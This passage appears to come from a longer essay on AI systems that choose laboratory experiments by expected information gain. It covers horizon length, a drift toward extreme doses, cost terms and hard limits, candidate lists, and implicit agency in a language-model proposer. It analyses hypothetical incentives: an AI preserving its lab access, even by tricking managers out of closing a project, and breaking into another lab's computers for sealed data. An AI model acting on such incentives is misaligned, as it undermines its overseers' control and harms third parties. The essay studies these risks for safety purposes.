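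*Dual-Frontier* also describes a check that doesn't require one. The check fixes two courses of action and evaluates both in every world that the evidence still allows, without running the search again. In the running example, suppose the evidence supports any forecast for B between 0.9 versus 0.1 and 0.7 versus 0.3. B would then yield at least 0.119 bits, more than A's 0.029 bits. If the range extended down to 0.55 versus 0.45, B might yield only 0.007 bits, and nobody could certify it as the better choice. The check should use fresh data or correct for the old data's role in selecting B. Otherwise the same lucky errors that led to B's selection could also make it pass.

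This is a better audit than reading the formula because it tests the actual choice, but it does so only by the standard that V sets. Expected information gain has no term for cost, injury or damage to equipment, which is one reason such rules can favor drastic experiments. An experiment could pass every check on its forecasts and still be too expensive or dangerous to run.

### Planning more than one experiment ahead

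So far the selector has scored one experiment at a time. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, installs a better detector. D tests neither hypothesis, so its expected information gain is 0 and the one-step rule does not choose it. But with the detector installed, B would give a positive result with probability 0.99 under H1 and 0.01 under H2.

| Two-turn plan | Expected gain in the first turn | Expected gain over both turns |
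|---|---|---|
| Run B, then run B again | 0.531 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Install the detector (D), then run B | 0 bits | 0.919 bits |

A rule that scores one turn picks B, while a rule that scores two turns picks D, even though both use the same forecasts and the same definition of information. Lengthening the horizon (the number of turns that count toward the score) has made a piece of equipment valuable as a means to later experiments.

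Access to the laboratory can become valuable in the same way. Suppose three turns remain, but there is an 80% chance that the laboratory will withdraw access after the first unless the system spends that turn obtaining an extension. Three runs of B would yield 0.862 bits on average. If the system runs B immediately, it has only a 20% chance of completing the other two runs, so its expected gain is 0.597 bits. If it obtains the extension first and then runs B twice, its expected gain is 0.742 bits, so a three-step rule would choose the extension.

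There is nothing wrong with asking for an extension, but the formula gives the same score to any action that preserves access equally well, whether it is an honest application or a trick that stops the managers from closing the project. This happens whenever the score counts later experiments, the list includes ways of protecting them, and the predictor can forecast which ways work, even if nobody writes self-preservation into V.

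The incentive in this example is limited because two equally likely hypotheses contain only 1 bit of uncertainty, and no plan, however long, can be worth more than that. After three positive results from B, only about 0.015 bits remain, so further access would be worth almost nothing. The limit rises as the questions become broader. The extreme case is a knowledge-seeking agent, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes as choosing the actions it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about its environment.

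A toy example in *Active Inference* (2026) shows how gaining information can increase an agent's control. A simulated agent looks for cheese and can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, visiting the cue is the only action with any expected information gain (1 bit). After the visit, the agent's "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can affect what it observes next, rises to about 1.585 bits, the maximum for three actions. *Active Inference* also notes that an agent needs some empowerment to gain any information. A laboratory system without instruments can't learn much from experiments, and a rule with a long horizon would take that into account.

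Keeping the horizon short removes much of this incentive. Bengio and colleagues listed short planning horizons in 2025 among the ways to make AI agents less dangerous. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a way of training agents on short horizons, includes a theorem that explains why this helps. A system has a control incentive over something if influencing it could raise the system's score. At each step, an agent trained with MONA has control incentives over the current state, its immediate reward and its overseer's approval, but not over later states or rewards, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning. The one-step selector isn't trained, but the same reasoning applies because its score doesn't depend on anything that happens after the current experiment.

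The theorem leaves one gap, because a MONA agent may still benefit from manipulating the person whose approval it receives. An experiment selector could have the same problem if its score included the chance that the laboratory accepts a proposal, since a misleading description might raise that chance within a single step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reviews other cases in which one-step systems have incentives to influence people, and cites work suggesting that a longer horizon can sometimes remove such incentives. In general, though, a system with a shorter horizon has fewer ways to influence people and less time to benefit from doing so.

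A bigger problem is deciding what counts as one step. If the candidate list contains a single entry called "install the detector and run B", the one-step rule scores it at 0.919 bits and picks it. A single entry could also cover a year of work, including raising money and hiring staff. The code would still count that as one step, but the predictor would be comparing long plans. An auditor who wants to limit the horizon has to limit how long each experiment lasts and what it may include, as well as the number of steps in the formula.

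A series of short steps can also achieve a long-term result. The one-step rule covers only the next experiment, yet applying it three times is expected to remove 86% of the uncertainty about H1 and H2. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that a system that works this way may be best understood as a succession of agents, each optimizing over a very short time. Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than building one AI with a long-term goal. That seems right for the experimental cycle, where the work moves in a consistent direction but no single choice gains anything from keeping the project going. Carlsmith's earlier paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds that short-horizon agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished using it.

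The one-step rule produces worse science because it never buys the detector. Carlsmith expects demand for AI with longer horizons, and laboratories would have this reason to want it. They could keep some of the benefit of a longer horizon by letting their scientists decide on equipment, funding and access, and using the rule only to choose among experiments that are ready to run. This takes more time, and the temptation to automate the scientists' decisions will grow if the predictor becomes better at them than the scientists.

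### Is a spreadsheet an agent?

The argument so far may seem to count too many things as agents. A scientist can enter the three information gains into a spreadsheet that returns the name of the experiment with the largest gain. If a predictor joined to a selector is an agent, the scientist seems to have built one too. Nobody worries about spreadsheets, so perhaps the equivalence between such a combination and an agent is only a matter of words.

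The objection is right that it takes very little for a system to fit the formula for an agent, and that fitting it doesn't make the system dangerous. But it is just as easy to describe a capable agent in harmless terms. In a comment on the 2025 paper, raymond d pointed out that one could train an AI simply to classify chess moves by quality. Labeling its outputs as moves would then make it a chess-playing agent, with no change to the model. So calling a system an agent or a classifier tells us little about how dangerous it is, and formal measures of goal-directedness accordingly treat it as a matter of degree.

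The spreadsheet differs from a dangerous system in how good its forecasts are and what it can do with them. A test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows how much the forecasts matter. It used a language model called Ibis0, which estimates the probability of a hypothesis. A fixed information-gain rule used these probabilities to choose experiments in three domains of biology, with 512 test cases in each. Across all three, the combination gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best leading general-purpose model did when it chose the experiments itself, although the two were statistically tied in one domain.

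When the researchers asked Ibis0 to choose without reasoning first, it did no better than naive methods. Its forecasts contained enough information to pick good experiments, but it took the rule to turn them into good choices. This is evidence against the idea that the selector is too simple to matter. A spreadsheet that took the same maximum over a scientist's rough guesses would choose only as well as those guesses allowed.

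The range of actions matters at least as much. The spreadsheet chooses among three experiments that a scientist has already considered, and someone still has to carry out the chosen one. A system that could choose any procedure it can describe, and send it directly to a robotic laboratory, would use the same formula with far fewer checks. Many systems fall between these two. Genewein and colleagues argue that even an AI that only answers questions is an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, though it has less control because it can act only through text.

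Someone can accept the equivalence and still approve of some of these systems. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues themselves allowed that people might safely operate narrow agents with sufficiently limited capabilities, and gave controlling drug-discovery equipment as an example of a restricted set of actions. The system that chooses among A, B and C easily meets that standard. It might not if its developers gave it a far better predictor, a longer horizon and direct control of the laboratory, even though the line of code that takes the maximum could stay the same.

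## Why information-seeking rules favor extreme experiments

A, B and C are fixed options, but many real experiments have an adjustable setting, such as a drug dose, a voltage, or how much of a field to burn. If the selector can also choose the setting, maximizing expected information gain often leads it to pick the most extreme value available, even though nobody programmed it to prefer large doses or high voltages.

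### The gain from a larger dose

The simplest case has one unknown number. Suppose that a response y depends on the setting x through

y = θx + ε

where θ is the unknown effect of each unit of x, and ε is measurement noise. Before the experiment, the predictor's beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance τ². The noise is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ².

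By Bayes' rule, one measurement produces a narrower normal distribution for θ. Its variance satisfies

1/(variance after) = 1/τ² + x²/σ²

The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log₂(2πev). Subtracting the entropy after the measurement from the entropy before it cancels the constants and leaves

EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + x²τ²/σ²)

The variance afterward doesn't depend on the result, so we don't need to average over possible results. For positive x, the gain always rises with x. The table gives some values for τ = σ = 1.

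| Setting x | Expected information gain | Measurements at x = 1 needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 1 |
| 10 | 3.33 bits | 100 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 10,000 |

The ratio x²τ²/σ² compares how much the response could vary because of θ with how much it varies because of noise. A larger x magnifies the effect of θ but not the noise. That is often good science, since one measurement at x = 100 is as informative as 10,000 at x = 1. The returns diminish, and each doubling of a large x adds only about 1 bit. But a selector that takes the maximum still picks the largest x allowed, because a larger setting always scores higher, even if only slightly.

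### The edge of the allowed range

Statisticians have long known a version of this result. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on choosing experiments, notes that the best design for estimating a linear model puts the measurements at the corners of the allowed region. If you take ten measurements of a straight line at settings between −1 and 1, putting five at each end makes the variance of the estimated slope about 2.5 times smaller than spacing them evenly. But measurements at the two ends can't reveal a bend in the middle. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early paper on information-seeking rules, suggests that the main weakness of these rules may be that they assume the right hypothesis is among those considered.

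The most informative setting can also lie at the edge of the allowed range when there are only two hypotheses. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, compared a response that keeps growing, x, with one that levels off, x/(1 + x). They let x range from 0.02 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The most informative setting was x = 1 whatever the current probabilities of the two hypotheses, as long as neither was certain. Because the noise is the same at every setting, an experiment is most informative where the two predicted responses differ most. The difference is x²/(1 + x), which is largest at x = 1.

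To have a 95% chance of becoming 95% confident in the true hypothesis, an experimenter needs 8 measurements at x = 1 and 332,510 at x = 0.05. When x is small, halving it multiplies the required number by about 16. Nee and colleagues also simulated experiments limited to eight measurements. Always measuring at x = 1 led to a correct and confident answer in 97.2% of runs, compared with 43.6% when the settings were spread uniformly over the range.

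These numbers are a strong reason to use the rule. But the selector would have chosen any upper limit it was given, so whoever ended the range at 1 effectively chose the experiment. A laboratory may set a limit that it expects to reach only rarely, but a selector like this one would routinely choose that limit.

### What happened in Bayesian optimization

Engineers met the same problem in Bayesian optimization, which looks for the setting that gives the best result, such as the strongest alloy, in as few trials as possible. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result at every setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The selection rule then favors settings where the predicted result is good or the uncertainty is high, and the uncertainty is often highest at the edges of the range, far from existing data.

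Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) reported in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* that most selection rules place too many trials at the edge of the range. Their remedy applies when the best setting is known to lie inside the range. If the rule proposes a point very close to the edge, the program skips the trial and gives the model an invented observation that results get worse toward the edge. This did at least as well as the standard method on 100 random test functions with three settings each.

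The problem grows with the number of settings. *BOCK* (Oh, Gavves and Welling, 2018) traces it partly to geometry. The outer 5% of a disk's radius contains about 10% of its area, but in a ball with 100 dimensions the same layer contains 99.4% of the volume. Nearly all the unexplored space is therefore close to the boundary. The paper's method stretches the center of the space and compresses the region near the boundary before fitting the model, and it worked with up to 500 dimensions. Like the invented observations, the method relies on a human belief about where the answer probably lies.

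Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, that a Bayesian linear model always puts the next trial on the boundary of the search space if the selection rule's score rises with both the forecast and its uncertainty. They then mapped the settings onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the center. This removed the pull toward the boundary, and the linear model matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to about 6,000 settings.

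Doumont and colleagues did this without changing the selection rule. The rule favored the edge because it was combined with a model that assumes larger settings can have ever larger effects. Checking the rule and the honesty of the forecasts separately would not reveal this preference.

Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, still list excessive exploration near the boundary among the difficulties of large search spaces. They ranked 17 methods on five benchmarks. The plain linear model had an average rank of 13.0, and the spherical version improved this to 8.2. But BOCK averaged 6.1 and a standard smooth model 6.6, so correcting the geometry is not the only way to get good results.

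Measuring at the edges can also keep a mistaken model from being corrected. *Model-based Design for GPs* describes a test function that varies mostly in the middle and is almost zero along the whole boundary. If the first dozen measurements happen to be misleading, the model treats the real pattern as noise and is most uncertain at the edges. The rule therefore selects points there, where the values are near zero. Those values fit the mistaken model, so the rule keeps selecting edge points and almost never selects one in the middle.

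### Where the pull stops

Information-seeking rules favor larger settings only while the hypotheses' predictions keep moving apart relative to the noise. For many biological responses, the predictions converge again at large settings. Suppose x is a dose and the chance of a positive result follows a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1. The chance reaches one half at a dose of 2 under H1 and at a dose of 4 under H2. Under both hypotheses, each extra unit of dose multiplies the odds of a positive result by 9.

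| Dose | Chance of a positive result under H1 | Chance of a positive result under H2 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.047 bits |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.047 bits |
| 10 | Over 0.99999 | Over 0.99999 | Almost 0 bits |

The best dose is 3, halfway between the two candidates, where the two hypotheses make the same forecasts as in experiment B. At a dose of 10, nearly every result is positive under either hypothesis, so the experiment is as useless as experiment C. In this case, an information-seeking rule avoids extreme doses on its own.

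With a finite set of hypotheses, the information gain is capped, at 1 bit for two hypotheses, but the best setting can still be at the edge of the allowed range. If Nee and colleagues had let x go up to 10, the best setting in their example would have been 10, because the gap between the responses keeps growing. Yet by their formula, a single measurement at about 2.1 would meet the 95% standard. The rule would choose a setting almost five times as high for very little extra information. In such cases, even a small penalty on x would lead the rule to choose a lower setting.

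Noise that grows with the dose can also stop the selector from favoring extreme doses, if it grows fast enough. In the linear example, if the noise variance is 1 + x²/100 instead of 1, the gain levels off near 3.33 bits but never falls, so the selector still chooses the largest setting. If the variance is 1 + x⁴/10,000, the gain peaks at 2.84 bits when x = 10 and then declines. This works only if the predictor forecasts the extra noise correctly, and the predictor may have no data from high doses to learn from.

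How strongly a rule favors extreme experiments also depends on what the laboratory is trying to learn. *Model-based Design for GPs* compares a rule that maximizes information about the whole model with one that minimizes the average uncertainty of its predictions. The first rule places many measurements on the boundary, while the second avoids it because a measurement in the corner of a square gives information about only a quarter as much nearby space as one in the middle.

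*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A laboratory needs predictions only for settings between 0 and 1, but takes measurements at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these measurements give about the model's parameters rises to infinity, while the information they give about the predictions falls to zero. The same problem appeared in the paper's experiments. When a rule chose training examples for their information about the parameters, a larger pool of examples led to worse predictions, because it contained more obscure examples for the rule to pick.

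Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend scoring experiments by what they reveal about the predictions people need. This helps with flexible models, in which a distant measurement may be irrelevant to the question. In the linear example it doesn't help, because every prediction depends on θ and the largest dose still reveals the most about θ.

### Putting a price on the dial

A direct remedy is to subtract a cost from the score. With τ = σ = 1 and natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the selector could maximize

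½ ln(1 + x²) − 0.05x²

The slope of this expression is x/(1 + x²) − 0.1x. For positive x, it is zero when 1 + x² = 10, so the best setting is x = 3. At that setting, the experiment is expected to yield 1.15 nats at a cost of 0.45. Without the cost term, the expected yield would keep rising with x, so there would be no best setting.

The answer depends heavily on the cost chosen.

| Cost term | Setting the rule picks |
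|---|---|
| 0.5x² | 0 (no experiment) |
| 0.05x² | 3 |
| 0.005x² | 9.95 |
| 0.05x | 19.95 |

If the penalty for harm is set ten times too low, the chosen dose more than triples. If the penalty treats harm as proportional to x when it is actually proportional to x², the dose rises almost sevenfold. Yet these two relationships may be very hard to tell apart using data from low doses.

Someone has to choose these numbers, and in doing so decides how much harm a given gain in knowledge justifies. A laboratory manager can look up the price of reagents or machine time, but not how many nats a patient's nausea is worth. The patient may have a better claim to decide that than the programmer who writes the 0.05. If the laboratory leaves the decision to the programmer, the cost term will probably reflect whatever is easiest to measure.

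Measuring an experiment's benefit in bits is also questionable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a measurement can distinguish two models without changing any decision, if both recommend the same intervention. Suppose H1 and H2 both imply that a drug is too toxic to sell. A company that only wants to decide whether to sell it has no reason to tell them apart, but the formula would still allow harm valued at up to 1 bit for a conclusive experiment. It would be better to weigh harms against the decisions an experiment could improve, though people would have to state those decisions in advance.

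Harms that nobody priced are a bigger problem. Suppose the experiment has a second dial, its duration z, which can range from 1 to 10 hours, and the response is now θxz plus noise. The programmer has put a price on the dose but not on the duration, so the score is

½ ln(1 + x²z²) − 0.05x²

The selector sets the duration z to 10 hours because more time brings more information and the cost term doesn't include time. The best dose then rises slightly, from 3 to 3.16. If the real damage depends on dose multiplied by time, it is more than ten times what it was in a one-hour experiment, but the cost term barely increases.

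In practice there may be hundreds of such dials, and some harms have no obvious dial. *Before Agents Decide* (2026), which discusses how AI agents gather information, recommends that the scaffold let them stop when the likely gain no longer outweighs the downsides. It also notes that extra observations can expose private data or create security risks. Neither problem would appear in a formula about doses. Screening each proposal for harm would catch some of these cases, but only those the predictor recognizes as harmful.

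Hard limits, which are one way to restrict the candidate list, avoid the need for an exchange rate. If the code doesn't allow x above 3, the rule can't choose a higher setting, however much information it would provide. But a limit on each run doesn't limit the total dose. In the linear example, eleven runs at x = 3 provide almost as much information as one run at x = 10, with a total dose of 33 instead of 10. If the harm builds up with the total dose, the limit has increased it. A laboratory would also need to limit the total dose and decide how often to reset the count.

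It would be sensible to use prices for ordinary expenses, where a moderate mistake is tolerable, and hard limits for injury or irreversible damage. The limits should be set at levels people would be content with every day, because the selector will often choose experiments right at those limits.

### Tampering with the source of information

Some ways of gaining information interfere with the source of that information, such as an instrument, a sealed record or the AI's own code. Expected information gain does not reward crude tampering. Suppose an option on the list rigs B's instrument so that it always reports a positive result. If the predictor correctly forecasts that result, the expected gain is zero, as it is for C. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward, which a system could increase by faking a good reading.

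An information-seeking rule can favor stealing real data. Suppose another laboratory keeps sealed results that would be positive with probability 0.99 under H1 and 0.01 under H2. Breaking into its computers would yield 0.919 bits, so a selector with that option would prefer it to B.

If the designers define the score loosely, other kinds of tampering can also raise it. For example, a selector scored on the gain recorded in the laboratory's log would benefit from making the predictor overconfident. The one-step rule doesn't have this flaw, because it calculates the gain with the predictor as it is now. If the score covers all uncertainty about the future, tossing a coin and reading the result would count as a gain of 1 bit, and the system could repeat this forever.

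Bengio and colleagues recognized the danger in their 2025 paper and proposed two safeguards. The first excludes hacking of information sources from the experiment's scope. The second treats the AI's own computations as external to the hypothetical world in which it evaluates experiments. In that world, a plan to alter the predictor's code would not change the code, so the plan would have no benefit. They write that this would ensure that the AI doesn't conceive plans to alter its code or environment in unintended ways.

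That conclusion is too strong. The second safeguard covers the AI's computations but not the other laboratory's sealed results, which are part of the world the experiment studies. Stopping the theft therefore depends on the first safeguard, which requires someone to define hacking. Recalibrating a sensor and tampering with it can involve the same physical actions, and installing a better detector, as in option D, deliberately changes the source of information. People can list the obvious abuses, but a capable system choosing among many options may find one they missed.

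The hypothetical world can also contradict the AI's data, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the correct probability is then undefined. A conditional probability divides the chance that two things are both true by the chance of the condition, and an impossible condition makes this 0/0. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective. Such a contradiction could arise if the data include records of the AI running on the laboratory's own computers. They suggest using a second copy of the AI as a guardrail. That could stop a dangerous answer, but an arbitrary forecast that looked harmless could still lead the laboratory to run a worthless experiment.

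Even if both safeguards work as intended, they remove the reward for interfering with the AI's computations but don't make the system avoid interfering. Suppose the most informative experiment would also overheat the AI's server room. In the hypothetical world, the servers are out of reach, so the forecast omits the damage and the experiment keeps its high score. The laboratory would still need a penalty or a hard limit to protect its computers.

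## How the list of candidate experiments limits the system

A hard limit removes experiments from the candidate list, which is the system's set of possible actions. None of experiments A, B and C involves raising money or breaking into another laboratory's computers, so a selector choosing among them will do neither, whatever rule it uses.

*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) describes an early system that chose experiments from a list it did not generate. Ideker and colleagues built it in 2000 to work out which genes in a cell switch others on or off. A program they called the predictor produced the gene networks that fit the data. A second program, the chooser, took those networks and the list of candidate experiments, and picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

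People can write the list themselves, have software build it from settings they allow, or let a generative model propose the entries. The list tends to get longer and harder to check from the first method to the last.

### Lists that people write

When people write out the list of candidate experiments, it is usually short. Sverchkov and Craven report tests in which software chose among 34 experiments on one human signaling system and 14 on another. The lists were limited to these experiments because biologists had already run them and could look up the results. A safety reviewer could read lists this short in an afternoon.

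The robot scientist Adam had a longer list, but every experiment on it followed the same pattern. Adam's task was to find out which yeast genes code for certain enzymes. As Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam took a yeast strain that lacked one gene, grew it with and without a particular nutrient, and compared it with ordinary yeast grown in the same two ways. If the missing gene codes for an enzyme, the strain should grow poorly until it gets the substance that the enzyme normally makes. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 of these experiments a day, and people only had to supply strains and materials. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12.

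In Adam's selection rule, the candidate list appears as an explicit term. The rule minimizes the expected cost of reaching a single hypothesis:

EC(M, E) = min [ Cₑ + P(e) · EC(M₊, E − e) + (1 − P(e)) · EC(M₋, E − e) ]

Here M is the set of hypotheses still under consideration, E is the candidate list, and the minimum runs over the experiments e in E. Cₑ is the cost of running e, and P(e) is the chance of a positive result. M₊ and M₋ are the hypotheses that would remain after a positive or a negative result. Nobody can calculate this exactly unless the list is small, so Adam used an approximation. In tests on genes with known functions, the approximation did better than choosing at random or always running the cheapest experiment, and about as well as graduate students.

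This rule looks ahead to the end of the investigation, and a long horizon can give a system an incentive to keep its access to the laboratory. Adam could not act on such an incentive because its list contained only experiments that grow yeast, and none of these could extend a grant or stop a manager from closing the project.

Limiting Adam to a list of experiments did not prevent scientific mistakes. After tests with 11 nutrients, Adam concluded that a gene called YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase. The gene actually codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, although Sparkes and colleagues think it might do both jobs. Adam's model of yeast didn't include this kind of regulation, so the rival explanation was never among its hypotheses. Adam could also test only growth, which is an indirect sign of what an enzyme does. People checked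 three of Adam's 12 confirmed results with conventional laboratory work.

Ross King, who helped build Adam, now sees such narrowness as a central obstacle. In his August review, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, he writes that today's systems usually take their actions from a "small, stereotyped and human-defined vocabulary" (King, 2026). Adam could choose only growth experiments. Its successor, Eve, could choose drug compounds and the conditions for testing them, and many automated laboratories choose only values such as temperatures and concentrations.

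King wants systems that can invent experiments rather than only select them. Such a system would have to find an observable difference between the hypotheses, an intervention and a measurement that could reveal it, and then a sequence of physical steps that a laboratory could carry out. King's main argument is that many great advances depended on new ways of observing, such as the telescope and DNA sequencing. A system that could choose only among existing instruments would never have chosen a telescope. But a system that can invent its own actions would lack the limit that made Adam easy to trust.

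King's complaint that lists are too narrow is compatible with the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who want a learned generator because experiments "cannot be practically enumerated". Adam's list was manageable because people had first reduced the question to one kind of experiment, while the list of everything a scientist might try has no obvious end. Bengio and colleagues also note that most research stays within one field, so AI systems specialized in that field might be enough for now. Specializing would keep the list narrow, though it could still be long.

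### When software combines the settings

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there are about 6,000 experiments that disable one gene, 18 million that disable two, and 36 billion that disable three. Sverchkov and Craven found that methods for simple experiments usually pick from a predefined set, while methods for complicated ones construct each experiment from its parts.

Suppose a laboratory machine has ten settings with twenty levels each. A reviewer could check and approve all 200 levels in an hour. But the settings combine into 20¹⁰ experiments, or about 10 trillion, and checking them all at one per second would take about 325,000 years.

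Checking the levels separately misses dangers that arise only in combination. Sealing a vessel may be safe, and so may heating it, but heating a sealed vessel can make it burst. A small team might manage to review the 18,000 ways to combine the levels of two settings, but there are more than 800 million ways to combine the levels of five. King similarly warns that an AI system in an automated laboratory may put together an unsafe sequence from operations that are each allowed.

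People can still control such a list by writing rules for it instead of reading its entries. Ouyang and colleagues compared 933 designs that met three conditions, one of which was that participants train on five examples of one category and four of the other. Sverchkov and Craven describe a gene study whose software could not select combinations of deletions known to kill the cell. Such rules work for long lists because a single rule can exclude a billion experiments, but they cover only the problems that somebody thought of. King therefore also recommends physical interlocks that no planner can override, continuous monitoring, and human authorization for hazardous or irreversible actions.

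### Selection pressure

A longer list also lets the selector move the choice further from what it would have been without the selector. Engineers often improve a language model's output by sampling n answers and releasing the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes how far this moves the output from the model's ordinary behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the same calculation works for experiments.

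Let u be the share of a proposer's possible candidates that score lower than a given one. A single random candidate is equally likely to have any value of u from 0 to 1. The best of n candidates has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

shift = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]

For the best of n candidates, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the shift is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This assumes that any particular candidate is rare among the proposals. The shift is smaller if the proposer often repeats itself.

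The last column of the table considers a dangerous type of experiment that makes up one in a million of the proposer's suggestions.

| Candidates | Shift in the choice | Chance that the list contains the dangerous type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 3.0 bits | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits | 63% |

With 20 candidates, the selector can make the dangerous type at most 20 times as likely as it was among the suggestions, even if that type always scores highest. With a million candidates, a type the proposer hardly ever suggests could become the usual choice. The risk depends on whether the rare experiments at the top of the ranking are also harmful, as some are when the rule favors extreme settings or stolen data. The number of bits doesn't measure this risk, since a shift of 18.5 bits toward harmless, informative experiments would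 be excellent.

If the selector reads all of a fixed list, the shift from a random pick is log₂ of the list's length. This is 1.6 bits for A, B and C, and 43 bits for the machine with ten settings. By this measure, about 36 choices, each from a million random candidates, involve as much selection as winning a game of Go, which needs 660 bits.

A laboratory can limit selection pressure by capping how many candidates the software scores, even when it can't review the candidates. The cap is easy to enforce in code. It works only if the proposer produces candidates more or less at random, because a proposer that has already searched through a million experiments may offer just the best 20.

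### The price of a shorter list

Removing experiments from the list can greatly reduce how much the system learns. If someone removes B in the running example, perhaps because it is dangerous, the rule selects A, which yields 0.029 bits per run instead of 0.531, about an eighteenth as much. One run of B leaves the laboratory 90% sure of one hypothesis, while reaching at least that level with A takes about 25 runs on average. If each run takes a week, removing B lengthens the work from one week to about half a year.

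If someone also removes A, only C remains. The selector always picks the highest-scoring entry, so it picks C even though C's expected information gain is zero. The list should therefore include an entry for running no experiment, which the selector picks unless another entry scores above some minimum.

Removing one experiment from a long list usually loses little information, but it may not reduce the danger much. Suppose the list also contains a version of B at a slightly lower voltage, with a 0.89 chance of a positive result under H1 and 0.11 under H2. With B gone, the selector picks this version, which is expected to yield 0.5 bits, only 6% less than B. If B was dangerous because of its voltage, the replacement is probably almost as dangerous. The laboratory would have to exclude every experiment above a safe voltage, and the information lost would then depend on how much the remaining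 experiments could reveal.

### When a language model proposes the experiments

A language model can suggest experiments that nobody has listed. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a system that combines such suggestions with an information-gain rule. The researchers tested it on a version of Zendo, a game in which a player tries to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of colored blocks. The player builds seven arrangements, learns whether each obeys the hidden rule, and then classifies eight new ones. Half of the new ones obey it, so guessing would get four right on average.

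The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote possible rules in plain English and revised the ones that fit the results badly. It also proposed arrangements that would support or refute each rule. Ordinary code then estimated how much information each arrangement would provide and picked the best. With ten candidates per turn, this system scored 6.55, compared with 5.26 for human players. When the language model chose the arrangements itself, the score fell to 4.72, below the 5.84 from random arrangements.

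The researchers also replaced the language model's proposals with those from a simple random generator and varied the number of candidates. The second column of the table shows the results of the best-of-n formula.

| Candidates per turn | Shift in the choice | Score with language model's proposals | Score with random proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 5.73 | 5.84 |
| 5 | 1.2 bits | 6.19 | 6.23 |
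| 10 | 2.0 bits | 6.55 | 6.55 |

The source of the candidates made almost no difference, but their number mattered. In this game, the selection rule accounted for nearly all of the system's success in choosing experiments, partly because random arrangements of blocks are easy to generate and often informative. A random sequence of laboratory steps would usually be useless, so a good proposer should matter much more in real research. The result may also differ with today's models, which are far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

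Newer models, however, have biases of their own in choosing experiments. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol on finding an unknown equation with three inputs. The equation had a peak that covered 7% of the range of one input, and the starting data missed it. Each model ran 32 trials of 12 rounds and chose two settings to measure in each round. Choosing settings at random would have put at least one measurement in the peak region in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 59% of trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 3%.

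One reason was that both models chose mostly whole numbers. The input could take any value from 0 to 10, but about four-fifths of their choices were whole numbers. In the nine trials where the peak region lay between two whole numbers, neither model took any measurements in it. The instructions didn't mention whole numbers, so nobody reading them would have known that the models had, in effect, shortened a continuous range to a list of about 11 values.

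GPT-6.1-Sol also tended to measure where its leading equations disagreed most, so it put 70% of its measurements at two values. None of those equations had a peak in the region that mattered, and they all gave similar predictions there. An information-gain rule would probably have led to the same mistake with the same equations, even if the candidate list had included the right settings. A simple program that kept measuring the middle of the widest gap between measurements reached the peak region in every trial, although it had the advantage of being given the input to vary.

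### Whether the goal moves to the proposer

A preference for whole numbers shows that whatever proposes the candidates can decide which experiments never happen, even though the preference isn't a goal. Suppose a proposer favors H1 and leaves B off the list. The predictor gives honest forecasts, the selector picks the best experiment on the list, and the laboratory runs A. H1 then remains plausible for longer than it should, but an audit of the forecasts and the selection rule would find nothing wrong. If the proposer offers only one experiment at a time, it makes the whole choice, and the rule has no effect.

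Screening the proposals for danger doesn't solve this problem, because a screen can only remove entries and would not reveal that B was missing. The predictor's training doesn't solve it either. It gives some protection against misleading statements from the Explainer, the 2026 design's learned proposer, but leaving out an experiment makes no forecast wrong, so the omission would not affect the training loss.

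Whether a goal has moved to the proposer depends on what the proposer is. A program that lists every combination of settings has no goal, and neither does the random generator from the Zendo tests, though their programmers' assumptions still shape the list. A language model, however, may have acquired goals in training. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency needed for creative thought in auditable code. The code that asks a language model for ideas can be audited, but the model's reasons for suggesting one experiment over another are in its weights. Using a language model as the proposer could therefore bring back the implicit agency that the predictor's training was meant to keep out.

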